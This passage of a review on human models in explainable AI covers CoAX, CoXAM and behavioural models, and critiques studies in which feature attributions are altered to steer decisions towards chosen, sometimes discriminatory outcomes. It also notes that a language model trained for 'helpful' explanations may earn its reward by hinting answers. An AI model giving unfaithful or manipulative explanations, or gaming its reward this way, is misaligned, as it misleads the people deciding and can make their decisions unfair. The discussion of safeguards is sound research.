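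In another scenario, David has told a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. When he asks it to explain its recommendation, it says that it favoured family-friendly parks for those reasons. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether his preferences influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant only used them afterwards to justify it. Mathur and Desai warn that such fluent answers may encourage too much trust. The conversation history serves as an informal human model, and the assistant can use it to make almost any recommendation sound personal.

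### Can the content stay faithful while the wording changes?

David's case illustrates the general objection that fitting an explanation more closely to its reader may make it less faithful to what the AI model computed, even if nobody intends to steer the reader. One reply is to decide what to explain before deciding how to say it, much as Herman proposed making a full description before adapting it. If the first step is faithful, the second can change the tone and vocabulary without changing the reasons.

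Buçinca and colleagues' system comes close to this arrangement. A formula produces the list of differences, so anyone can check GPT-4's sentences against it. The first author read the explanations used in the experiment and found that GPT-4 sometimes confused indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors. Checking the explanations by hand for every patient in a hospital would be impractical, and the researchers suggest that other AI agents could do it.

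An accurately worded list of reasons can still be unfaithful to how the AI reached its recommendation. When the simulated AI gave wrong advice, its recommendation came from the human model's weights, but the reasons shown to participants came from the expert's weights, which favoured a different exercise. The researchers designed it this way to control the errors, but a real system could have the same fault if its explanation and its prediction came from different calculations.

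The gap is wider in the fake-review system. Naveed and colleagues separate content from wording, but they already base the content on how shoppers reason. They write that the prompt does not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient to help people understand a result. The second prompt could therefore reword the first answer perfectly without revealing why ChatGPT called the review fake. It could also reinforce a shopper's mistaken belief. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished until the study's examples showed otherwise.

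Another problem with the reply is that fitting the reader can change an explanation's content as well as its wording. With predicted foils and selective highlights, the human model helps to choose the content. Someone who had boxing in mind for Natalie might need to hear about intensity, which the comparison with resistance training leaves out. An explanation made up entirely of true sentences could still mislead the reader about a consideration that the software omitted. Greying words out is safer than deleting them because the full list stays on the screen, although the list is only as faithful as LIME.

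The evidence supports the reply only where a separate calculation determines the reasons and people can check the wording against that calculation. It does not extend to a language model that explains its own verdict, because Naveed and colleagues did not test faithfulness. They could start by removing only the contradiction about the two presents from the review and asking ChatGPT to classify it again. If ChatGPT still called the review fake, the contradiction would not have been necessary for the verdict, however convincing shoppers found it.

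## Simulating how people reason with an explanation

A human model can predict that someone will choose resistance training, or dismiss the word "this", without representing how they reach their answer. Similarly, a neural network fitted only to people's responses, like the one in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), may predict that an explanation will fail without showing where the reader's reasoning goes wrong.

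Suppose three doctors see the bar chart for the 66-year-old patient with the 30 percent score hidden, and all three guess that the score is below 20 percent. One looked only at the bar for the earlier negative biopsy. Another ignored the chart and relied on a patient she remembered. The third added the bars correctly (14 + 7 + 3 − 6 = 18) but forgot that they start from an average of 12. An accuracy measure treats these mistakes as the same, although the third doctor needs a clearer chart and the second needs a reason to look at it. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) make the general case for going beyond accuracy, which is that researchers can probe the algorithms that produce behaviour by fitting computational models to it.

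### What people do with the bars

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) applies this idea to feature attributions. They note that earlier studies had found that some explanations did not help people or even made them perform worse, but had mostly guessed why. Their model of the human, also called CoAX, simulates a person doing forward simulation.

The researchers first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting how an AI model would classify cases with five features each, such as the alcohol and acidity of a wine. The two possible answers had neutral names, Type 1 and Type 2. Some students saw no explanation. Others saw either importance scores, which show how strongly features supported the AI's answer but not which answer that was, or signed attributions, which also show the direction. The researchers identified four strategies from the transcripts and wrote a formula for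 each.

| Strategy | What the person does | How CoAX represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Learns which few features usually separate the types and ignores the rest | Compares the case with remembered ones on the features that best separated the types so far |
| Salient features | Looks at the features with the highest importance scores for this case and recalls cases with similar values | Compares the case with remembered ones on those features only |
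| Attribution sum | Weighs the bars for one type against the bars for the other | Adds the signed scores, guessing any missing signs from remembered cases, and converts the total to a probability |
| Importance patterns | Learns patterns in the importance scores and ignores the features' values | Compares importance scores, instead of values, with remembered ones |

The last strategy is a misreading, because how much a feature matters also depends on its value. One student concluded that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint mattered more than alcohol. Some students gave up on the importance scores and went back to watching a few features.

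With signed attributions, every student added up the bars, usually starting with the longest. Yang, Folke and Shafto took SHAP to assume a reader who does this, and these sessions are some evidence that such readers exist. But the task encouraged adding, because the AI's answer was hidden and the bars pointed towards one type or the other.

### Two readers of the same chart

All four strategies can draw on memory. Even the attribution sum needs it unless signed attributions are on the screen, because the person has to recall similar cases to work out which type each feature points to. CoAX represents memory with instance-based learning, a theory that people decide by recalling similar past cases. Each remembered case has an activation, A, which falls with the time t since the person saw it:

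A = −0.5 × ln(t)

The person can recall the case only if A is above a retrieval threshold, ρ. A recalled case then gets a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the new one:

S = exp(−αd + A)

Here d is the distance between the two cases on the features being compared, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d increases. For the three strategies that match whole cases, the probability of answering Type 2 is the Type 2 cases' share of the total weight.

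In an invented example, a new wine has an alcohol value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The signed attributions are 1.0 towards Type 2 for alcohol and, towards Type 1, 0.8 for vinegar taint and 0.7 for sulphates. One reader adds them and gets 0.5 towards Type 1. CoAX multiplies this total by a sensitivity, ζ, and uses a curve to convert the result into a probability. If ζ is 2.8, close to the average that the researchers later fitted, this reader answers Type 1 about 80 percent of the time.

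A second reader ignores the bars. He has learned that alcohol usually separates the types, and he compares the new wine with three he has seen. His α is 10 and his retrieval threshold is −2.6.

| Earlier wine | Alcohol | Type | Time since seen | Activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 100 | −2.3 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 25 | −1.6 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 400 | −3.0 | Not recalled |

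Wine A has 85 percent of the recalled weight, so he will probably answer Type 2. If he could also recall wine C, which has exactly the same alcohol level, the figure would drop to 58 percent.

If the AI's answer is Type 1, the second reader is wrong. According to CoAX, he may need to be told that several short bars can outweigh a long one, or he may need more practice before the bars disappear. The researchers have to infer his strategy from a series of answers, because the two readers may well agree on most wines.

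### The main study

Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed questions about the display. Each person worked with one dataset (wines, incomes or types of forest) and one kind of explanation or none. In each of two sessions, participants had ten practice cases with feedback. They then predicted the AI's answer for 18 cases with the explanation and 18 without it. The table gives the percentage they predicted correctly.

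| Explanation in practice | Shown during the test? | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions | Yes | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Importance scores | Yes | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Signed attributions | No | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Importance scores | No | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| None | No | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Signed attributions gave the best results while people could see them, partly because adding up the bars nearly gives the output that the experimenters hid. On the forest data, where the attributions came from SHAP, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 56.6 percent when the bars were removed, slightly below the accuracy of people who had never seen an explanation.

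The researchers write that, when no explanation was shown, people who had practised with explanations did significantly better than people who had practised without them. Their pairwise tests support this in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine data.

They then fitted every CoAX strategy to each person's answers and kept the one that fitted best. When signed attributions were shown, the attribution sum was the best-fitting of the four strategies for everyone. Without them, it still fitted best in 32 to 65 percent of sessions, depending on the dataset, and the sensitive-features strategy fitted best in the rest.

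With importance scores, the best-fitting strategy varied much more. It was attribution sum in 37 to 39 percent of sessions, salient features in 18 to 37 percent, importance patterns in 3 to 7 percent, and sensitive features, which makes no use of the explanation, in 22 to 35 percent. People whose answers fitted attribution sum were the most accurate, and on the income and forest data those who ignored the scores were the least accurate. Average accuracy alone would not have shown that perhaps a quarter or a third of people were not using the scores.

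Random choice best described a further 14.2 percent of participants. Some of them may not have been trying. Others may have used a strategy that none of the 20 students mentioned, since CoAX has no other category for them.

### Does CoAX fit better than the alternatives?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning methods: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. They report two measures, and lower is better on both. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when a human model gives high probability to the answers that people actually gave. Flexible models tend to do well on it because they can bend to fit chance patterns. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each adjustable parameter. With n answers and k parameters,

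BIC = 2 × (total NLL) + k × ln(n)

| | No explanation | Importance scores | Signed attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL per answer, CoAX | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| NLL per answer, best alternative | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| BIC, CoAX | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| BIC, best alternative | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.3 |

CoAX has the better likelihood in all three conditions. For signed attributions, however, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method both have a better BIC than CoAX. The nearest-neighbour method's BIC is 22.3 and CoAX's is 25.7, although the paper prints CoAX's in bold as the best fit. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* gives a rule of thumb that treats a BIC difference below 2 as no difference and one between 2 and 6 as small but real. By that rule, CoAX's leads in the other two conditions count as no difference, while the 3.4 by which it trails the nearest-neighbour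 method for signed attributions is small but real.

The printed BIC values are doubtful. The attribution sum has three fitted parameters, and with 18 answers and an NLL of 0.31 the formula gives 19.8, which would be better than the neural network's value. Five parameters would give 25.6, close to the printed figure. Predicting every answer by coin toss requires no parameters and gives a BIC of 25.0, which is better than CoAX's figure in all three columns. That should be impossible, because random choice was one of the options and the researchers chose the option with the lowest BIC for each session. Until someone corrects the table, readers cannot tell from it whether CoAX's better likelihood comes from describing people's reasoning or from having more ways to fit 18 answers.

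The strategy shares need a different check, called model recovery. Researchers simulate people who use a known strategy, fit all the rival strategies to the simulated answers, and see whether the right one fits best. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* calls this a fundamental part of good practice. Bin Rawshan and colleagues do not report it for CoAX. It matters here because two strategies that agree on most of the 18 cases would be hard to tell apart, so some of the people classed as ignoring the explanation may have been using it badly.

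### Rules, weights and the cost of thinking

CoAX assigns each person one strategy per session, but people may switch when a strategy is slow or keeps failing. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim build that choice into a second human model, CoXAM. They use it to compare two ways of explaining an AI model as a whole. Rules form a small decision tree, which the reader follows from one threshold to the next. Weights are fixed numbers, and the reader multiplies each feature value by its weight and adds the results.

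Another 24 undergraduates thought aloud, this time with six features. They did forward simulation and a harder task, changing one feature so that the AI would give the other answer. The researchers found seven strategies. When shown weights, some students did rough arithmetic, while others only noticed whether each value looked high or low and which way it usually pushed the AI's answer. When shown rules, they traced the tree. To change the AI's answer, they worked backwards from the weights by arithmetic or by intuition, moved a value across the threshold at the top or the bottom of the tree, or repeated a change they had made before.

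CoXAM simulates the forward-simulation choices with drift-diffusion, a theory in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answers. Write z for the strength of the evidence, b for the boundary and s for the noise. Then

Probability of the answer that the evidence favours = 1 / [1 + exp(−2bz / s²)]

Average time = (b / z) × tanh(bz / s²)

For weights, z is the sum of the contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values. Contributions of +4 and −2 give 2/6, or 0.33, while a single contribution of +2 gives 1. Both cases sum to +2, but the conflict makes the first harder. With b and s both at 1, the simulated person gives the favoured answer 66 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second. She can reach 88 percent in the first case by raising her boundary to 3, but she then takes about seven times as long.

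The simulated person then chooses the strategy with the highest value, which is the probability of being right minus a penalty for each second of thought. On the wine data with the explanation on screen, intuitive weighing was right 75.5 percent of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while tracing the tree was right 72.1 percent of the time and took 8.7 seconds. With a penalty of one percentage point per second, weighing has the higher value, 64.3 to 63.4, but with a penalty of two points, tracing does, 54.7 to 53.1. A person cannot know these figures in advance, so the researchers trained the part of CoXAM that chooses the strategy on four other datasets, which stand in for past experience.

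The main study had 340 online participants, and another 300 failed the comprehension questions. Each person saw rules, weights or a random alternation of the two, for either wines or mushrooms. Each had 40 trials of each task. The explanation was sometimes hidden, so that participants had to remember it.

People given rules predicted the AI's output much more accurately when they could see the decision tree than when they had to remember it. Their accuracy was 78.7 percent with the tree visible and 63.9 percent without it for mushrooms, and 74.8 and 63.9 percent for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. CoXAM accounts for this by storing each threshold and branch as a separate memory, so failing to recall one can stop a person from following the tree, whereas intuitive weighing needs only a rough sense of each feature's direction. For mushrooms, another possible explanation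 is that people were right only 65.6 percent of the time with the weights visible, so they had little accuracy to lose when the weights were hidden. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much either kind helped beyond practice with feedback.

Neither weights nor rules worked better in every case. With the explanation hidden, people scored 72.3 percent on wine with weights and 63.9 percent with rules. With it visible, they scored 13 points higher on mushrooms with rules than with weights. When people had to change the AI's answer for a wine, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. CoXAM attributes part of the difficulty of this task to people repeating an old change as a shortcut. In its simulations, people given rules did this on about 43 percent of trials, although it was the least successful strategy.

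CoXAM's fit is more convincing than CoAX's, and its BIC values do follow from the formula. For forward simulation, they range from 48.8 to 54.1 across six combinations of dataset and explanation, which is better than the 55.5 for random guessing. But 12 of the 14 figures for the alternative models are worse than random guessing, so beating them is weak evidence for CoXAM. For people given rules about mushrooms, where the decision tree was short and suited the data, a simpler model fits better than CoXAM's theory of memory, noise and effort. It assumes that people follow the tree, with one parameter for random slips, and has a BIC of 47.1, compared with 52.5 for CoXAM.

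CoXAM also reproduced average accuracy in the 12 forward-simulation conditions to within about 1.8 points, using parameters fitted to the same people. Its account of why simulated people prefer rules when they see both formats is less secure, because it depends on how long each strategy takes. The researchers assumed it takes one second to read an item and two seconds to do a calculation, and they did not try to match people's actual response times.

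### From predicting the AI to deciding about a patient

Both human models simulate only how people work out the AI's output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues defend this by arguing that people must understand the AI's predictions to work well with it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly treats forward simulation as a minimal requirement that does not guarantee good joint performance. But a doctor who can already see the score does not need to add up the bars to find it, and may use a quite different strategy or none.

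In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants plates of food and asked them either to predict a simulated AI's answer about the fat content or to give their own answer with its help. The explanations were similar plates or lists of ingredients. People who predicted the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar plates more, while those who gave their own answer preferred and trusted the lists more, even though they noticed the AI's errors better with the plates. These results are mostly about ratings, but the researchers suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation and deciding does not, which would affect strategies too. If so, the share of people who ignore importance scores could be higher in real decisions than in the CoAX study. The researchers also suspect that thinking aloud makes people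 try harder, which is a reason to check strategies against the answers of people working silently, as both of Bin Rawshan and colleagues' main studies did.

The participants were students and online workers, and the researchers chose unfamiliar topics and neutral labels to limit the effect of prior knowledge. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also excludes most of the knowledge a doctor would use. On the income data, the most familiar of the three CoAX topics, the salient features strategy was more common than the sensitive features strategy. The researchers suggest that knowing the subject helped people see which features mattered in each case. A urologist reading a record with 200 entries might also use strategies that are unnecessary for a record with five.

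A version for her would need a richer memory than ten practice cases. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reviews several theories of how experts reason. In one, experienced doctors match a patient to an "illness script", a structured memory of how a disease usually presents. In another, they recognise a familiar pattern and evaluate possible plans one at a time. The paper also reports a study in which 25 physicians thought aloud about treating sepsis with AI information. They used the information for purposes such as resolving contradictions and considering alternatives, and no strategy in CoAX or CoXAM corresponds to these.

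The simulated doctor would also need separate estimates of what the AI will say and what is wrong with the patient, and a rule for combining them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes a simple one: a person follows her own judgement when she is confident and otherwise follows the AI with some probability, which falls if it has often contradicted her when she felt sure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a way to calculate the results of such a rule. Suppose the doctor alone is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, independently of each other. When she is wrong and the AI is right, she accepts its advice with probability C. When she is right and the AI is wrong, she accepts it with probability F. Then

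Accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − F) + (1 − h)mC

With h at 0.80, m at 0.85, C at 0.6 and F at 0.3, her accuracy is 86.6 percent, barely better than the AI's. If an explanation raised C to 0.7 and lowered F to 0.1, her accuracy would be 90.7 percent. The formula has no term for the explanation, so C and F would have to come from the steps of thought.

Private information would change those probabilities from one patient to the next. A doctor who knows about the urinary infection should be more likely to reject a high score when the PSA bar is long than when the scan bar is long. The human model could include a probability that she has private information about PSA, and a step in which she discounts the PSA bar before weighing the others. To fit this step, researchers could give an extra fact about a patient to some doctors but not to others or to the AI model, then compare how the two groups use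 the same chart.

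## Learning from decision records how people respond to explanations

Hospital software could record every patient, score, explanation and final decision. With enough records, a statistical model might learn that doctors usually order a biopsy when the longest bar is for the scan and less often when it is for PSA. A human model that only has to predict what people will do is a behavioural model. Unlike CoAX, it makes no claims about the steps in a person's reasoning, so researchers can judge it entirely by how well it predicts decisions they did not use to fit it.

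### How three kinds of help enter the prediction

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) uses one framework to predict people's decisions under three forms of AI assistance. With immediate advice, people see the AI's recommendation and its confidence from the start. With delayed advice, they give their own answer before seeing the recommendation. With explanation only, they see which inputs mattered most to the AI model but not what it recommended.

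The framework starts from how a person would decide alone. Each input xᵢ has a value between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ, and

P(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−Σ wᵢxᵢ)]

People weigh inputs differently, so the researchers estimate a range of likely weights from decisions people made alone, then average the prediction over that range. Each form of assistance changes this calculation differently.

Immediate advice shifts the weights. If the AI recommends "yes" with confidence c, each wᵢ becomes wᵢ + cδᵢ, and if it recommends "no", wᵢ − cδᵢ. The researchers fit δ to each person. It is positive for someone who tends to trust the AI and negative for someone who tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose a doctor considers a PSA value of 1 and a scan value of 0.5, and her weighted total is −0.4, which gives a 40 percent chance that she orders a biopsy. The AI recommends a biopsy with 80 percent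 confidence, and her δ is 0.5 for both inputs. Both weights rise by 0.4, which raises her total to 0.2 and the predicted chance to 55 percent. If her δ were −0.5 for both inputs, the chance would fall to 27 percent.

With delayed advice, the person's first answer is evidence about her weights. The framework discards any weights that would have produced a different first answer, then shifts the rest, using one δ when the AI's advice matches her first answer and another when it differs.

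An explanation alone redirects attention. The framework calculates one probability from the highlighted inputs and another from the remaining inputs, and mixes them:

P(yes) = δ × P(yes, highlighted inputs) + (1 − δ) × P(yes, other inputs)

If the PSA level alone would give a probability of 0.8 and the rest of the record 0.3, the predicted probability is 0.65 for a doctor with a δ of 0.7. It is 0.45 for a doctor with a δ of 0.3, who pays less attention to the highlight.

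To test this, the researchers had 202 online workers each judge whether 30 patients had diabetes, using six facts about each patient. Of these workers, 53 had no help from the AI, which was right 87 percent of the time. For each of the others, the researchers fitted δ to half of the person's decisions and used it to predict the other half. The table compares the framework with the best of the standard alternatives on each measure. As before, a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, and giving each option a 50 percent chance would score 0.693.

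| | Immediate advice | Delayed advice | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, unified framework | 0.435 | 0.413 | 0.563 |
| NLL, best alternative | 0.522 | 0.446 | 0.549 |
| Decisions predicted correctly, unified framework (%) | 80.0 | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| Decisions predicted correctly, best alternative (%) | 76.8 | 81.2 | 72.8 |

The framework predicts responses to advice better than the alternatives do, but it predicts responses to explanations no better than an ordinary logistic regression. Some of its lead may come from extra data. It draws on the decisions of the 53 people who worked alone, while the alternatives had to learn each person's habits from about 15 decisions. Li, Lu and Yin found that its advantage was largest when they had few decisions from each person, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from knowing how a typical person decides.

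The fitted values also differed with people's scores on a three-question test of reflective thinking. Highlighted inputs had more effect on people who got every question wrong than on people with middling scores. Immediate advice had the most effect on people who got every question right, perhaps because they had noticed how accurate the AI was.

### Adjusting the explanation to change the decision

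A model that predicts how people respond to an explanation can also help to choose one. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin train a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the feature attribution. The network also receives each feature's value multiplied by its attribution score, so that it can represent how a large score draws attention to that value. The training data came from 272 people who each made 15 decisions. Some saw LIME or SHAP scores, and others saw scores that the researchers had randomly removed or exaggerated.

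Someone then chooses a target decision, and the software looks for scores that make the network predict it. The AI's recommendation does not change, and the only other requirement is that the sum of the new scores still points towards it. On the doctor's bar chart, for example, PSA could drop from +14 to −6 and age could rise from +3 to +30. The chart would still meet this requirement, although it would give a false account of the AI model. The method does not need access to the AI model.

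Li and Yin tested two kinds of target with 1,189 new participants, each of whom saw SHAP, LIME or one kind of adjusted score. The first was a better decision, obtained by statistically combining the AI's recommendation with independent human judgement. The combination was generally more accurate than either alone. The second was an outcome chosen in advance for a particular group, regardless of the correct answer. For incomes, the target was "above $50,000" for every man and "below" for every woman. For reoffending, it was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not" for every white one. For text, it depended on the passage's political leaning or the group it insulted.

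| Task | AI's accuracy (%) | Decisions the network predicted correctly (%) | Better decision as target | Chosen outcome as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76 | 74 | More accurate | Wider gap in false positives |
| Reoffending | 62 | 79 | More accurate | Wider gap in false positives |
| Biased text | 79 | 65 | More accurate | Wider gap in false negatives |
| Toxic text | 86 | 76 | No significant change | Wider gap in false positives, marginally significant |

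The last two columns compare adjusted scores with SHAP and LIME. A gap in false positives means, for example, that people wrongly predicted reoffending more often for one racial group than for the other. In three of the four tasks, the adjusted scores made people's decisions measurably less fair on one of the two error rates. The evidence was weaker in the fourth. On toxic text, people were already right more than 80 percent of the time with ordinary explanations, which left little room for improvement.

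The gains in accuracy do not show that people understood the AI model better. The target included human judgements, which SHAP and LIME do not use, so the adjusted scores could have helped people by passing on those judgements without explaining the model any better. Li and Yin did not test whether just showing people the combined answer would have worked as well.

Participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility, satisfaction and fit with their own reasoning, and rated their trust in the AI. Neither kind of adjustment significantly changed these ratings. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. Their evidence is indirect, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and the survey had no question about whether anything looked wrong. But the participants had no access to the original scores, so it is hard to see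 how they could have detected the manipulation.

### Choosing what to show and when

A behavioural model can also choose which parts of an explanation to show without changing their content. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, used GPT-4 to write a short analysis of how each input might support an AI's prediction about income or reoffending. For example, GPT-4 wrote that ten years of education made a high income less likely. Showing people every analysis, or showing the analyses one at a time in random order, did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone.

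The researchers then trained a behavioural model on people's reactions and used it to choose which analysis to show next. People were significantly more accurate, overrelied on the AI less, and had fewer analyses to read than with the other ways of presenting them. GPT-4 wrote every analysis to support the AI's recommendation, so the selection presumably reduced overreliance by withholding the most persuasive ones when the AI was likely to be wrong. The analyses were also GPT-4's guesses about the AI model's reasons, so choosing among them did not make them faithful to those reasons.

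Other policies decide whether to explain at all. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For each question, the policy chose whether to offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only on request.

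The policy uses a table with 64 situations. Each combines the topic of the question, whether the AI is right, how well the person has done so far on that topic and at the start, and whether she enjoys demanding thinking. The researchers used the answers of 142 people who received varied help to estimate how often people in each situation answered correctly with each kind of help. When the aim is immediate accuracy, the policy picks the kind of help with the highest estimate. The table is therefore a very simple behavioural model that adapts to individuals only by sorting them into broad groups.

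In a first experiment with 316 people, this policy led to more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. It produced complementary performance among people who enjoy demanding thinking, who were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent unaided and 71.4 percent for the AI. In a second experiment, with 964 people, the policy also beat both always giving explanations without recommendations and choosing the help at random.

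However, the policy's inputs included whether the AI was right about each question, which no hospital would know in advance. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The policy could therefore withhold wrong recommendations and show correct ones. If people had followed every correct recommendation and been right on 59 percent of the remaining questions, they would have scored about 88 percent. A real policy would have to rely on the AI's confidence, and it could withhold correct recommendations or show wrong ones when that confidence was misleading.

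### Persuasion and understanding leave the same record

All of these methods choose whatever is predicted to produce a target response, and a person sets that target. A hospital could use the same behavioural model to help doctors find cancers or to make them order more of a profitable procedure. *When AI Persuades* (2026) treats the explanation as something an attacker can exploit through its reasoning, evidence, social tone and appearance.

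Even with a good target, a behavioural model does not distinguish an explanation that informs people from one that merely persuades them. Suppose a longer scan bar leads two doctors to order a biopsy. One goes back to the image, finds the suspicious area and raises her estimate of the risk. The other assumes a long bar means cancer. Both records contain the same case, explanation and decision, so the model learns the same thing from each. The difference matters when the bar is wrong, because only the first doctor has a good chance of noticing.

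Private information makes this worse. A doctor who declines the biopsy because of the infection will look like an exception. If the target is a biopsy, the software may show her a more forceful chart than it shows her colleagues, and so push her to disregard the infection, which the AI model has no data on.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise Li and Yin's approach for steering people's responses without improving their understanding of the task. They instead train a language model to write explanations that lead to correct decisions. Their participants read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The explanations listed things to look for but never gave a verdict.

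In the first stage, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with explanations from three commercial language models. The volunteers were right 51.3 percent of the time, about as good as guessing. The researchers trained a behavioural model on these decisions. It predicted 71.0 percent of decisions about new texts correctly, compared with 60.8 percent for a version that ignored the explanation. The researchers then trained another language model, Qwen 3.6, by rewarding it for explanations that, according to the behavioural model, would probably lead people to the right answer.

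In a randomised experiment with 693 people, accuracy was 63.7 percent with these explanations, after adjusting for differences between participants and between texts. It was between 51.0 and 55.1 percent with explanations from the same language model trained in three other ways. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much the new explanations improved on unaided judgement.

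It is also unclear how the explanations worked. Shu and colleagues point out that an explanation can imply an answer without stating it. For example, one AI-written post described feeling "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation that tells readers to look for neatly balanced emotions suggests that an AI wrote the post, while one that tells them to look for informal, emotional language suggests that a person did. In the first stage, people correctly identified 65.3 percent of AI-written texts when the explanation used words associated with AI writing, such as "polished", and 37.3 percent when it used words associated with human writing, such as "typo". The researchers note that this comparison does not show that the wording caused the difference.

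Still, it suggests that a language model could earn the reward simply by working out the answer and hinting at it. When the researchers trained Qwen 3.6 to give its own verdict, it judged 85.7 percent of the test texts correctly, so it would often have had a correct answer to hint at. People who followed such hints would make better decisions without getting better at recognising AI writing, and a hint based on a mistake would mislead them. Testing people afterwards on texts without explanations could help to separate the effect of following hints from that of learning to recognise AI writing, but the experiment measured only decisions made with an explanation on the screen.

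### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A defender of behavioural models can point out that people manipulated explanations without them. For example, the attack that Kumar and colleagues describe hides discrimination from SHAP without using any facts about the reader. But a behavioural model lets people aim the manipulation at a chosen decision and automate it, which makes safeguards more important.

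One proposed safeguard is to require explanations to be faithful. Li and Yin's experiments in effect tested a very weak version of this requirement, that the scores must add up in favour of the AI's recommendation. Their adjusted scores met it and still made decisions less fair. A stricter rule could keep every score close to the original, or use the human model to choose only among explanations that have passed a faithfulness test. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule. It would probably reduce the benefits as well as the harm, since the scores that improved decisions were also allowed to differ from what the AI model computed. Someone could also still choose a faithful explanation that leaves out an awkward fact.

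Another is disclosure, which assumes that people can resist influence once they know about it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides some evidence against this, although its AI personalised arguments using a profile of each person instead of a behavioural model. The 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and demographic details while keeping the same recommendation and evidence. In this group, 59.2 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were roughly double.

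Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by it, but it still swayed them. Their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and other qualities did not change significantly. No ranking was objectively right, so the study cannot show that anyone decided badly. Noticing that an argument is tailored is also different from being clearly warned about its purpose, but Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which personalised messages outperformed generic ones even when people knew about the personalisation.

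An audit could detect manipulated explanations even if the decision-maker notices nothing. It would have to check more than the AI model, because Li and Yin's method leaves the model unchanged. The auditor could rerun SHAP or LIME on stored cases and compare the results with the scores that people saw. The auditor could also compare error rates between groups, which is how Li and Yin detected the effect of their own manipulation when participants' ratings did not reveal it.

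Li and Yin also recommend protecting the decision records needed to train a behavioural model, and teaching people about explanations before they use them. They tested neither precaution, and none of these studies tested an audit as a safeguard. Comparing error rates would also be difficult for biopsies, because the hospital may not learn for years whether patients who did not have a biopsy had cancer.

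## Giving evidence for the person's own hypotheses

If software steers a doctor towards a target decision, someone has to set the target. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving that choice to the doctor, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. The doctor names a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it without recommending anything.

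Miller compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice, even when unsure of it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and points out what speaks for and against it. Miller thinks most decision-support software resembles Bluster. Only three of more than 100 people surveyed at a talk preferred Bluster, but he doubts that people would choose the same way in practice. He expects experiments to show that people choose the tool that takes less effort and make worse decisions as a result.

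One of his two objections to a recommendation that comes with a justification is that it takes control from the decision-maker. If the software recommends a biopsy, a contrastive explanation can give the doctor reasons why a biopsy is better than waiting, but it won't give her the reasons in favour of waiting.

Recommending an answer and justifying it also does not match how people decide. Miller relies on a theory by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who studied experts at work. In their account, experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then look for evidence about each. A justified recommendation makes a doctor work out why the software produced its answer instead of what is wrong with the patient. Asking for her own answer before showing the recommendation helps somewhat, but the explanation she then gets is still about the software's choice.

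Evidence against a hypothesis matters as much as evidence for it. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for signs that it was wrong.

### A human model that fits everyone

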